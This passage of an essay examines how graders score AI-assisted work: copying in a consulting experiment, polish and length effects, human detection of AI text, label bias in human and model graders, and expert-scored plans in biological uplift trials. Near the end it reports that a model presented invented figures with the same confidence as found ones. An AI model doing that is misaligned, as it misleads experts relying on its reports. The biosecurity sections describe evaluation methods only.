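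GPT-4 wrote much of the text that graders read from the AI groups. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared each submitted answer with the most similar response GPT-4 had given that consultant, on a scale from 0 (every character changed) to 1 (an exact copy). The most common average was about 0.87, which a consultant could reach by changing a few words per answer. Copying was even more common after the training. They point out that a consultant may have spent many prompts improving a response before copying it, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the consultant stopped thinking.

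Copying would also help explain why weaker consultants gained most, because if everyone submits much the same text, those who started lowest will improve most. According to the Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), AI users in the bottom half on the practice task improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%. Some of that difference would have appeared without AI, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next.

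### Spelling, grammar and length

To test whether graders simply preferred clean text, Dell'Acqua and colleagues counted spelling and grammar errors in 6,127 answers with LanguageTool, an open-source checker. The checker found no errors in about half of the answers written without AI and in about 73% of those written with it. Adjusting for the number of errors per 100 words reduced the gain from 1.51 to 1.44 points with training and from 1.36 to 1.29 without it. (The starting figures differ slightly from the main ones because this analysis treats each answer separately.)

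So errors account for only about 5% of the gain. They mattered much more in the pre-AI essay experiments, but the consultants made few mistakes in the first place. The check rules out only the simplest version of the polish explanation, because an answer can be free of errors with or without headings, smooth transitions and a confident tone.

When the researchers adjusted for the total number of errors instead, answers with *more* errors got higher grades, by about 0.12 points per error. The likely explanation is length, since a longer answer has more room for errors and may also earn a better grade. Differences between questions may explain some of the pattern, since a memo is longer than a slogan and graders may have been more generous with it. Either way, the result is a hint that longer answers tended to get higher grades, even though graders were told to ignore length.

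The researchers needed word counts to calculate the error rate, but they did not publish an analysis that adjusts for length or report whether the AI groups wrote longer answers. I expect those groups did, given how easily GPT-4 produces text. Adjusting for length, as some chatbot leaderboards do, would have shown how much of the 30% to 34% depends on length. It would not have settled whether the graders were biased, because a longer answer can also contain more good points.

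### GPT-4 as a grader

The researchers also had GPT-4 score the answers. The prompt told it to imagine it was a writing professor and a "harsh grader" who was not afraid to give scores of 1, 2 or 3. GPT-4 still gave much higher scores than the MBA students did, with an average of 7.10 for the group without AI.

The gain from AI in GPT-4's scores was 19% with training and 17.1% without, far below the 33.9% and 29.9% in human graders' scores. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4's higher baseline score of 7.10. GPT-4 gave the AI groups an extra 1.35 and 1.22 points, nearly as much as the human graders' 1.48 and 1.31, which would have been gains of 21% and 18% from the same baseline. The two kinds of grader also separated the groups about equally well. AI access and the same kinds of background variables explained 65% of the variation in human scores and 64% in GPT-4's.

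This is surprising, since one might expect a model to favour text it had largely written. GPT-4 may have had little room to do so, because the AI groups already averaged about 8.4 out of 10 and a larger gain would have required many 9s and 10s. It also scored answers one at a time, and a side-by-side comparison might have revealed a preference. Or the human graders may have favoured GPT-4's style as much as GPT-4 did, in which case similar gains would reflect a shared bias.

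The working paper weakly suggests that GPT-4 favoured its own text. Among consultants with AI, those who copied more got higher scores, and copying everything rather than nothing raised the predicted score by about 1.2 points. The paper doesn't identify who gave these scores, but they start at about 7.5, which is too high for the human graders and close to GPT-4's usual level. If GPT-4 did give them, the pattern could be self-preference, but it could also mean that the consultants' edits made good answers worse, or that better prompts produced responses that needed no editing.

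### Two regrades by designers

Dell'Acqua and colleagues say they added a regrade to address feedback about the subjective grades, apparently from reviewers of an earlier version. They recruited five product or industrial design students with footwear experience, whom they call shoe design experts, and had them grade the work in two ways.

For the first regrade, the researchers split the lists of shoe ideas from question 1 into about 3,850 separate ideas, shuffled them, and asked the designers to rate the creativity of each one from 1 to 10, disregarding grammar and spelling. Four designers rated each idea. The designers did not know the purpose of the study or that some ideas came from people with AI. For the second regrade, three of the designers graded whole answers to all 18 questions, and nearly every answer received two grades. They were paid by the hour and had unlimited time.

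| Graders | What they graded | Average without AI | Gain with GPT-4 | Gain with GPT-4 plus training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | Whole answers, 18 questions | 4.38 | 1.31 (29.9%) | 1.48 (33.9%) |
| GPT-4 | Whole answers, 18 questions | 7.10 | 1.22 (17.1%) | 1.35 (19.0%) |
| Designers | Single shoe ideas, creativity only | 4.04 | 0.47 (11.7%) | 0.57 (14.0%) |
| Designers | Whole answers, 18 questions | 4.50 | 1.61 (35.9%) | 1.75 (38.9%) |

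The same small pool of designers found a gain about three times as large in whole answers as in single ideas. Splitting up the lists removed their layout, introductions and any advantage from offering more than ten ideas, so polish may well have contributed to the difference. But at least four other things changed at the same time.

The first regrade covered one question and the second covered 18, and GPT-4 may have helped more with a memo or a market analysis than with inventing shoes. Comparing the designers' grades for the full lists in question 1 with their grades for the separate ideas would check this, but the article does not report the grades for the full lists.

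The criteria also differed. The designers rated single ideas for creativity alone, and an idea can be practical and well explained without being very creative. The researchers note that these ratings ignored business viability. A single idea gives a grader less to judge, which may keep scores closer together and shrink any gap measured in points.

Repetition may also have counted against the AI groups. In the working paper's analysis, ideas from consultants with AI resembled one another more than ideas from those without it. A designer who reads thousands of shuffled ideas will see the popular ones repeatedly and may stop finding them creative, while somebody who grades one list at a time might not notice the repetition. If repeated ideas got lower scores for this reason, the smaller gain would reflect a real lack of originality across the group, not the missing polish.

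Finally, splitting the lists did not remove all of the polish. An idea can be as bare as "dead lifting shoes" or come with a catchy name and a fluent description. The designers had instructions to overlook grammar, but they still saw the rest of the wording. The 12% to 14% gain may therefore partly reflect polish, and the difference between the two regrades does not measure how much polish raised the ratings. The first regrade is still the best evidence in this half of the experiment that AI improved the substance, because a gain remained after most of the presentation was gone.

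### Does agreement between graders rule out bias?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that the matching results from different kinds of graders are "strong evidence against systematic evaluator bias" and against the idea that AI text systematically fools graders. The regrades do rule out the tastes of a few MBA students and rushed grading by designers as explanations for the gain.

But the argument works only if different graders would have different biases, and most educated readers like fluent, complete and well-organised text. Designers may even rely on these qualities more than MBA students do when they grade a press release or a market segmentation, since their expertise is in designing shoes. That could be one reason why the designers found a larger gain in the whole answers. They may also have recognised better work, and their grades are consistent with both explanations.

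The graders also agreed less than one would expect from the argument. In 2023, when each answer had two graders, the gain was 42.5% with training and 38% without. With three graders, it fell to 33.9% and 29.9%. The article does not specify whether the researchers kept the first two grades and added a third. If they did, the gain with training in the third set of grades alone must have been only about 0.95 points, or 19%, compared with 1.75 points in the first two. All the graders would still have favoured AI, but the size of the effect would have depended heavily on who did the grading.

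The researchers' measures of agreement raise the same issue. The average intraclass correlation between the MBA students was 0.34, ranging from 0.14 to 0.59 depending on the question. This measure treats one grader being consistently harsher than another as disagreement. By a different measure, Gwet's AC2, their agreement was 0.81, which by convention is almost perfect. The version used here gives a lot of credit for near misses, so two graders three points apart on the 10-point scale still get 89% of the credit. There are good reasons to prefer either measure, but as with Noy and Zhang's graders, neither shows what the graders were agreeing about.

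The business case is the best test of the claim because it is the only part of the experiment with an independent standard. The combined scores from BCG consultants and business students were higher for the groups that were wrong more often. This shows that experienced people can prefer AI-assisted work for reasons unrelated to whether its main conclusion is right. It does not prove that the MBA students and designers made the same mistake with the shoe questions, because the business-case graders were scoring coherence. The article's discussion is more cautious than its section on the regrades, and lists possible bias in the subjective grades as a key limitation of the study.

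## Graders who know or guess that AI wrote the text

The designers who regraded the BCG shoe ideas did not know that some ideas came from consultants with access to GPT-4, but graders who often use chatbots may recognise the prose anyway. The effect of suspicion on the measured gain depends on how much more often graders suspect the AI group's texts than the other group's, and on how much it changes a score.

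### Exam markers without a warning

In the summer of 2023, researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted GPT-4's answers to take-home exams in five undergraduate psychology modules. They entered 63 submissions under the names of 33 invented students, alongside 1,134 real ones (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). Some exams required four short answers and others a 1,500-word essay. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a standard prompt and changed nothing in its answers except to delete any reference lists. The markers were lecturers and trained PhD students who did not know about the study.

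Graders flagged four of the 63 AI submissions (6%) for poor practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. They flagged none of the 17 essays. The undetected AI submissions scored on average just over half a degree class (a class spans about ten percentage points) above real students' work. In the one final-year module, however, the three AI essays got grades towards the lower end of the students' range.

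The school had told the markers to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material from outside the course, or cited references that didn't support the claims. Nearly all the markers knew that students could cheat with AI, and some had run exam questions through ChatGPT to compare the results with suspicious answers.

But flagging a script starts a formal process against a student, so 6% is a lower bound on how often markers had doubts. A marker who found an answer oddly smooth could have let it pass, or taken off a few marks without reporting it. Few seem to have taken off marks, given the high grades, but nobody knows what the same answers would have scored from markers with no suspicions.

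### Heavy users as detectors

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) got a very different result in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* by asking people to look for AI. They collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had language models write a counterpart to each, with the same title and a similar length. Freelancers read the articles in batches of 60, judged whether a human or AI wrote each one, and explained their decisions.

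Four of the freelancers didn't use chatbots, or used them only for tasks other than writing. In the first batch, they identified 57% of the AI articles but also mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is barely better than guessing. They still rated their certainty at 4 out of 5. Five others, who often used chatbots for writing or editing, identified 93% of the AI articles in that batch and mislabeled only 3% of the human ones. Over all five batches, the majority vote of these five misclassified one of 300 articles.

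That near-perfect score was for the panel as a whole, and its members' accuracy varied a lot. One member treated informal language as a sign of a human writer, but o1-pro, an OpenAI model, used contractions and colloquialisms. This reader caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles, and none of those it wrote with instructions to avoid typical AI habits. Another member mislabeled 30% of the human-written articles in one batch as AI-generated. Russell and colleagues also chose the panel partly by results, since they recruited four of the five members for their resemblance to an early reader who had performed very well.

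Experience explains part of the gap between the two studies, and the task explains much of the rest. The freelancers knew that they were looking for AI, and they faced no penalty for a wrong accusation. Half of their articles were by AI, compared with a known 5% of the exam scripts. Across all batches, the five heavy users caught 87% of AI articles on average and wrongly flagged about 6% of human ones. If equally accurate readers marked 1,000 exam scripts, 50 of them by AI, they would catch about 43 and wrongly accuse about 53 real students. With more than half of the accusations wrong, a sensible marker would hesitate to flag anyone. If half of the texts were by AI, about 94% of the texts that the same readers flagged would be AI-written.

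Ordinary readers usually do about as badly as the non-users. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants whose accuracy was 50% to 52%, and reports that training raises accuracy only to about 55%. Teaching experience doesn't seem to help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a German study of academic writing in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

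Readers' judgements may also change as they work through a pile. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants overall could not distinguish human news texts from those written by any of six models. They became more accurate over their first 15 to 20 judgements, but after about 30 their accuracy fell and they increasingly answered "fake". Something similar could happen to a grader with a long stack of memos, though graders don't usually have to decide who wrote each text.

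### What gives AI text away

Vocabulary was the most common clue for the heavy users, who mentioned it in 53% of their explanations. They knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", while the non-users distrusted any fancy word. Sentence structure came next at 36%, such as listing exactly three items. The heavy users also noticed vaguely optimistic endings and quotations in which every expert speaks the same way. One reader noticed the names people were given. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

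The two groups of readers differed most clearly on grammar. Non-users took correct grammar as a sign of a human author. Heavy users had learned that people make more mistakes than models do, so they saw the polish that raises ratings as evidence of AI too. Clean grammar can therefore raise one grader's rating and lower another's, or pull a single grader's rating in both directions.

Much of this style comes from *post-training*, the further training that turns a model that only continues text into a helpful assistant. During post-training, developers reward the polished, well-structured answers that human raters prefer. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by giving models from before and after post-training the same human-written openings from news articles, college essays, fiction,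 opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the human text's length. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged 98.5% of the continuations by post-trained models, but only 9.2% of those by the same models before post-training.

Deleting the author's name, the file details and a stray "Here is the rewritten version" doesn't hide a text's source, because the style remains in the word choice and the structure of every paragraph. The texts in this comparison had no labels and even began with a person's words.

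Disguising the style is difficult too. Russell and colleagues compiled their readers' clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to avoid them when writing articles, but the panel's majority vote was still right about all 60 articles in that batch. Anand and colleagues had more success by changing the model itself. They found a direction in its internal activity that distinguishes the post-trained version from the original, and removed it as the model wrote. In 8 of 11 models, this cut Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 percentage points, and the text seemed to stay relevant and coherent. The method must run while a model is writing, so it cannot help researchers whose reports are already written.

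### Does suspicion lower the score, or a low score raise suspicion?

Readers tend to give lower ratings to texts they believe are AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that admissions officers recognised AI writing "reasonably well" and gave markedly lower scores to essays they thought were very likely AI-generated. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reports a Czech experiment in which readers gave lower ratings to poems they thought were AI-written, although the actual AI poems scored about as well as the human ones or better.

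Neither pattern proves that the belief caused the low scores. A reader may first find a poem lifeless and then conclude that a machine wrote it. The admissions study has some evidence of this, because an automated scoring procedure also gave lower scores to the essays that officers suspected, though not as low as the officers' scores. Researchers have to assign the belief at random to separate the two explanations.

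*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested how authorship labels affect judgments of style. The study used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. For 30 of the styles, Haverals and Martin paired the published English translation with a version by GPT-4. Each of 556 people read five pairs and chose which text in each pair matched the style better. A random third saw no labels, a third saw correct labels naming Queneau or GPT-4, and a third saw those labels swapped. Thirteen language models did the same task.

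| Labels shown | People choosing the GPT-4 text | Models choosing the GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

When the labels are correct, a person who chooses Queneau may be responding to the writing or to the name. Swapping the labels separates these effects. Because the texts are the same in both conditions, subtracting one result from the other leaves only the effect of the label. That effect was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models, in favour of whichever text seemed human-written.

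The 13.7 points combine two changes, since swapping the labels takes the AI label off one text and puts it on the other. Correct labels lowered the share choosing GPT-4's text by 7.5 points compared with no labels, which is more relevant to an experiment in which graders learn which texts had AI help. These figures measure changes in choices rather than scores. When two texts are about equally good, a slight preference can reverse a choice, so even the models' 34 points need not mean a large drop on a grading scale.

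Part of the effect on people may be due to Queneau's fame, because the labels named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels and found similar results, but only with models. People also decided faster when they had labels, in about 90 seconds instead of 116, perhaps because they relied partly on the labels instead of reading as closely.

One exercise suggests that a checkable rule limits the bias. In a lipogram, the writer must avoid a particular letter, here "e", but GPT-4's text used it nine times. People chose this faulty text less often when it carried Queneau's name (6 of 33) than when it carried GPT-4's (12 of 31). These numbers are too small to show a reversal, but they give no sign that people excused the mistakes because of the famous name. The name apparently did sway models, which chose the text 64% of the time under Queneau's name, up from 29% under GPT-4's.

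### Telling readers about AI help

Most professional texts are written partly with AI, and readers may judge them differently depending on the kind of help. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 407 short essays and stories. Some writers worked alone, some had ChatGPT edit their drafts, and others had it write the first draft. Another 786 people rated the texts from one to five stars, and a random half of these raters learned what help the writer had.

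Raters gave lower scores to essays and stories when they knew that ChatGPT had written the draft. Knowing that ChatGPT had only edited the text lowered the ratings of stories but had no significant effect on essays. Separate scores for qualities such as organisation and even grammar also fell, like a halo effect in reverse.

Disclosure lowered the scores of ChatGPT-drafted essays by 0.32 stars among raters who were confident in their own writing and by 0.23 among the less confident. Familiarity with ChatGPT mattered more, as the drop came mainly from less familiar raters, who took 0.39 stars off these essays. Because raters reacted differently, their scores for the same ChatGPT-drafted essay also varied more after disclosure.

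Larger experiments on creative writing don't support applying these results to graders in general. If the results did apply, people who dislike AI text would often fail to recognise it, those who can recognise it would mind less, and undisclosed AI help would lower ratings little with either group. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Disclosing AI use lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, with no consistent difference by familiarity with AI tools.

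They did find that the penalty was hard to remove. In one experiment, they asked some readers to judge a story's objective quality and coherence instead of its artistry, and the penalty was about the same. In another, they used prize-winning short stories by human writers. Readers liked these less when told that an AI model had written them, and the drop was just as large when they were told that a person had written them using AI. Readers reacted more mildly to edited essays in Li and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because authenticity, the most consistent explanation for the penalty in the data, matters more to readers of fiction.

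The penalty is reliable but small compared with ordinary differences in taste. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an early report on the first of these experiments, shows that the label explained less than 1% of the variation in readers' ratings of poems. The penalty could still matter when comparing group averages, because averaging largely cancels out differences in taste but not the penalty.

None of these experiments used professional graders scoring business reports or technical plans. Haverals and Martin cite research in which people trusted algorithms more than humans for objective tasks such as forecasting, so an AI label might do less harm to a market analysis than to a poem, and might even help the analysis.

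### Labels and model graders

A language model used as a grader is hard to blind. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading models now recognise AI text about as well as specialised detectors, and can often name the company behind it from a single sample. (Whether they favour text like their own when it carries no label is a separate question, which belongs with automated grading.)

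Labels can change the reasons models give as well as their choices. In a second study, Haverals and Martin had 14 models judge one another's versions of the Queneau exercises, and swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons. Under correct labels, models praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the published translation's Cockney version as commitment to the accent. With the labels swapped, one model called the same text "nearly incomprehensible". For the lipogram, one model even praised GPT-4's version for leaving out the letter "e". A model grader's written justification is therefore weak evidence that the grader judged the text on its merits.

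Newer models react less strongly to a subtler cue, the filename. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave three models four documents he had written and changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". Each model scored every combination of document and filename 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10. Compared with the same documents under a neutral filename or Popov's first name, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored documents with AI names 0.09 points lower on average and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 lower, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 higher. On 90 AI-written texts, all three models gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under human names.

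Filenames affected some documents' scores more than the averages show. Sonnet's score for one document differed by 0.85 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring filenames, almost half the gap between its average scores for the best and worst documents. Four documents are too few to show when such large differences occur, but giving every file a neutral name before grading is an easy fix.

### What suspicion does to a measured gain

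The figures for people allow a rough estimate of the suspicion term. Suppose a grader who is certain that AI drafted an essay takes off 0.3 stars, about what Li and colleagues' raters deducted. The detection rates come from Russell and colleagues' freelancers.

| Grader | Suspects AI texts | Suspects human texts | Change in suspicion | Removed from the measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy chatbot user | 87% | 6% | 0.81 | 0.24 stars |
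| Non-user | 57% | 52% | 0.05 | 0.02 stars |

If AI really improved the essays by half a star, graders who use AI heavily would miss almost half of the improvement, and graders who don't use it would miss hardly any. A heavy user and a non-user would therefore disagree about the AI group's essays even if they had identical views on good writing, and the average of their scores would depend on how many of each the researchers hired.

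The non-users' row also shows that false suspicion barely changes the estimated difference between the groups. These graders suspect more than half of all the texts, so they mark down both groups about equally. This is unfair to individual writers and makes the scores noisier, but suspicion biases the comparison much only when graders are good at spotting AI.

This calculation probably overstates the effect, since graders judging an argument will be less alert to AI writing than people hired to look for it. It also assumes that suspicion lowers scores. If graders expect AI to produce better analysis, failed blinding could instead raise scores, adding to any reward for polish.

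A suspicious grader is sometimes more accurate. Some of the Reading markers became suspicious because an answer cited references that didn't seem to exist, and an answer deserves to lose marks for that. But a grader who checks references only when the prose sounds like ChatGPT will miss invented or careless citations in the other group's texts. The comparison is then unfair, even though the AI group lost marks for real faults.

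Graders are also more familiar with AI text than they were in the first experiments. Most of the professionals in Noy and Zhang's study had never used ChatGPT in early 2023, but many graders hired today will have read AI text for years. If a new experiment finds a smaller gain than Noy and Zhang did, AI may help less with the new task, or more of the graders may have recognised its style.

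## Expert-scored plans in biological uplift studies

A biased grade in the experiments described so far distorts an estimate of how much better people work with AI, but in a biological *uplift study* it can distort a decision about public safety. An uplift study is an experiment, usually randomised, that measures how much AI access improves people's performance over a baseline such as internet access. Biological uplift studies test whether a language model could help somebody cause mass harm. Researchers can't let participants attempt this, so many trials ask for a written plan and have experts score it.

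The scores influence AI developers' decisions. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company tightened the protections on Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because, given better evaluation results, the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, name Anthropic's trials as one factor in that decision.

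The quality of a plan like this depends on whether it would work, and nobody will carry these plans out to check. The graders' judgement is therefore usually the only evidence of quality, whereas the BCG researchers could compare the scores for their business case with a known right answer.

### OpenAI's trial with 100 people

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, a random half could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. Everyone did five written tasks that took 20 to 30 minutes each. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version, which sometimes refused.

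Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote a detailed rubric for each task based on model answers. One of the firm's experts scored every response from 1 to 10 on three qualities. *Accuracy* meant including all the key steps, *completeness* meant including the details needed to carry them out, and *innovation* meant finding new approaches. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them with a model grader.

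Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. Innovation scores were low in every group. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, a standard precaution because when many tests are run, some will look significant by chance. Without that correction, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant.

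The trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 SD, and the correction makes detection harder. The gain in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment was only 0.45 SD.

The human graders did not see which answers had AI help, but they may have been able to guess, because answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and contain more relevant details. The second expert confirmed existing scores instead of grading from scratch, which makes it harder to know how closely two experts would have agreed independently.

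### More knowledge or more writing?

OpenAI acknowledges that the longer answers' gain in completeness might reflect how much people wrote down rather than how much they found. Language models produce long answers full of relevant information, while people searching the internet don't always record every detail they find, even when they consider it important.

Suppose two people each find ten useful details. One types six into the answer box, and the other pastes a chatbot's answer that includes nine. A completeness rubric will favour the second person, although both know the same things and the first could look up the missing details again. The grader has counted correctly, so this is a different problem from a preference for long texts, but anyone who reads the score as a measure of what people can do will still be misled.

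OpenAI's appendix fits this explanation. The biologists' version of the model wrote longer lists than the ordinary one (18 items instead of 10 in one example), and the biologists' completeness scores rose twice as much as the students'. But the biologists also asked more detailed questions, and the model refused them less often, so they may really have learned more.

Written detail is also useful, since someone who has to follow a plan weeks later or hand it to a colleague is better off with nine details on the page than six. How much of the gain in completeness counts as substance depends on whether the study is meant to measure the document or the person who wrote it.

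### A rubric with prerequisite steps

The accuracy rubric guarded better against padding. If a participant missed an early step, graders gave no credit for the more advanced steps in that part of the task, because those would be impossible without it.

Restoring a company's files after a computer failure is a harmless example of how a rubric with prerequisites differs from a simple points total. Suppose the rubric has five steps worth two points each, and the first is to obtain the password for the encrypted backup. One plan describes the first three steps correctly and gets vague after that. Another omits the password but describes the other four steps in detail. A points total gives the first plan 6 and the second 8. A rubric with prerequisites gives them 6 and 0, which is the right order because nobody can use the second plan without the password. Adding more chatbot-written detail about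 the later steps would not raise its score.

Although this kind of rubric protects against padding at the end of a plan, it is harsher on people who leave early details unwritten. Whoever wrote the second plan may have known about the password and thought it too obvious to mention. The plan would lose two points for the omission under a points total, and all ten under the stricter rubric. Language models tend to include obvious details, so AI access might raise accuracy scores partly by preventing such omissions.

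If GPT-4 had only made people write more, completeness should have risen more than accuracy. That happened among the students (0.41 for completeness, 0.25 for accuracy) but not among the biologists (0.82 and 0.88). The biologists' result slightly favours a real gain, but the estimates are too uncertain to be strong evidence.

Prerequisites also make automated grading harder, since the grader has to judge whether the steps are in a workable order as well as whether they appear. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a model grader at RAND and used it to score laboratory instructions from 11 language models in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. In preliminary checks, it matched human experts who used the same rubrics. They list step order among the unsolved problems in their rubrics and call for a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy.

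A match with human experts doesn't rule out a shared bias towards length, and neither does agreement between people. OpenAI's third check therefore adds less assurance than a third independent measurement would.

### RAND's panel of eight experts

An earlier RAND trial, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), found no gain from access to a language model. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, each team in one of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

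Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of feasibility into a viability score using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product:

> viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises lopsided plans, so a strong section can't fully make up for a weak one. Scores of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3.0, but scores of 5 and 1 give only 2.2, although their ordinary average is also 3. One team with a language model got 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37 instead of the ordinary average of 2.88. But the formula doesn't protect against polish that raises both scores.

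The plans written with a language model scored 3.30 on average and the others 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the minimum score for a satisfactory rating.

The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. That range is consistent with a real benefit, and also with a decline that was hidden because graders modestly rewarded polish. Mouton and colleagues write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND concluded on publication that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state actor, which is a stronger claim than data from 12 teams can support.

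RAND does not say whether the scoring was blinded, but polish probably biased the scores less than in most of the experiments covered so far. Teams had up to 240 hours and so had time to tidy their documents without AI, whereas Noy and Zhang's writers had less than half an hour. In many cases the models also gave little help with substance or prose. One model often refused to answer, and teams using the other lost time checking its claims.

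As an additional safeguard, the experts met for two days after scoring the plans alone. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score spoke first, followed by the one with the highest, and everyone then submitted a final score. This lowered scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the measured difference between the groups, probably because one expert had noticed a flaw that the others had missed. If so, discussion can correct for polish that hides errors, which averaging the original scores would not do. However, the final scores are no longer independent, and a confident speaker can sway the whole panel.

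One extra team's result shows how much the scoring process mattered. Its plan arrived late, so only four experts scored it, and they did not hold the discussion. The plan scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 in the study, but would have ranked second with half a point less.

### Counting critical failures

Anthropic had biodefence experts score plans against a rubric in its 2025 trials. Participants had up to two days to write their plans, using either basic internet resources alone or the internet and a version of Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic also counted *critical failures*, errors or gaps that would stop a plan from working. The groups with Claude 4 models scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies for the real world and does not mention in its article whether the experts were blinded.

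A count of fatal mistakes is harder to distort with polish than an overall score, because good material elsewhere in a plan does not make up for a fatal mistake. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's report on the model's abilities and risks) describes a trial that used both measures. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. The rubric had 96 points and 18 tests for critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

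The 12 participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were also significantly better than those of six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures over five attempts, so the human participants seem to have added little.

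These averages can improve a lot while hardly any plan becomes usable. If every test were equally difficult and failures were independent, a plan would pass all 18 tests about 0.03% of the time at an average of 6.6 failures, and 0.7% of the time at 4.3. Anthropic treats an average below 1.8 as a notable result, but at 1.8 only about 15% of plans would pass every test. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker plans, which would make flawless plans more common than these estimates suggest. A points total out of 96 would show steady progress but not how far the plans were from working.

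Small groups also make the counts noisy. In an earlier trial, participants using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but the difference may also be chance.

Counting failures also relies on graders noticing them. In Atlassian's experiment, polish made reviewers less likely to spot two fundamental flaws in a proposal. A list of 18 things to check should reduce that risk because it makes graders look for each problem, but it can't help with mistakes that aren't on the list. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, chemistry experts who tested Claude Mythos 5 found that it presented figures with equal confidence whether it had found, estimated or invented them. The experts could tell the difference only by recalculating the figures.

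### Trials in which everyone has the model

Several of the 2026 exercises had no group without AI. The table shows who graded the written plans and how well a reader can judge the blinding from the published descriptions.

| Trial | Graders | Blinded to AI help? | Group without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Two experts, then a model grader | Yes, the experts | Yes |
| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | Eight experts, with discussion | Not stated | Yes |
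| Anthropic, 2025 | Biodefence experts | Not stated | Yes |
| Anthropic, protocols, April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Anthropic, scenarios, April 2026 | Several outside experts | No, all plans had AI help | No |
| Anthropic, team exercise, June 2026 | Independent experts | No, all plans had AI help | No |
| Anthropic, team exercise, September 2026 | Independent experts | No, all plans had AI help | No |

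Only OpenAI mentions a model grader for people's plans. In the April scenario trial, ten biologists wrote plans with Mythos Preview, and graders judged how likely each plan was to succeed and how much the model had contributed. No plan scored highly on both. To judge the model's contribution, the graders had to know that the writers had used AI.

The June and September exercises tested whether AI can replace specialist knowledge. Each team paired a biologist, either a specialist in the subject or a generalist, with a person skilled at using language models, and had 16 hours to write a research plan for a beneficial purpose. In June, two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, which Anthropic takes as a sign that access to Claude Mythos 5 cancelled out the difference in expertise. In September, with Claude Mythos 5.1, the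 specialists scored slightly higher, but Anthropic reports that graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan.

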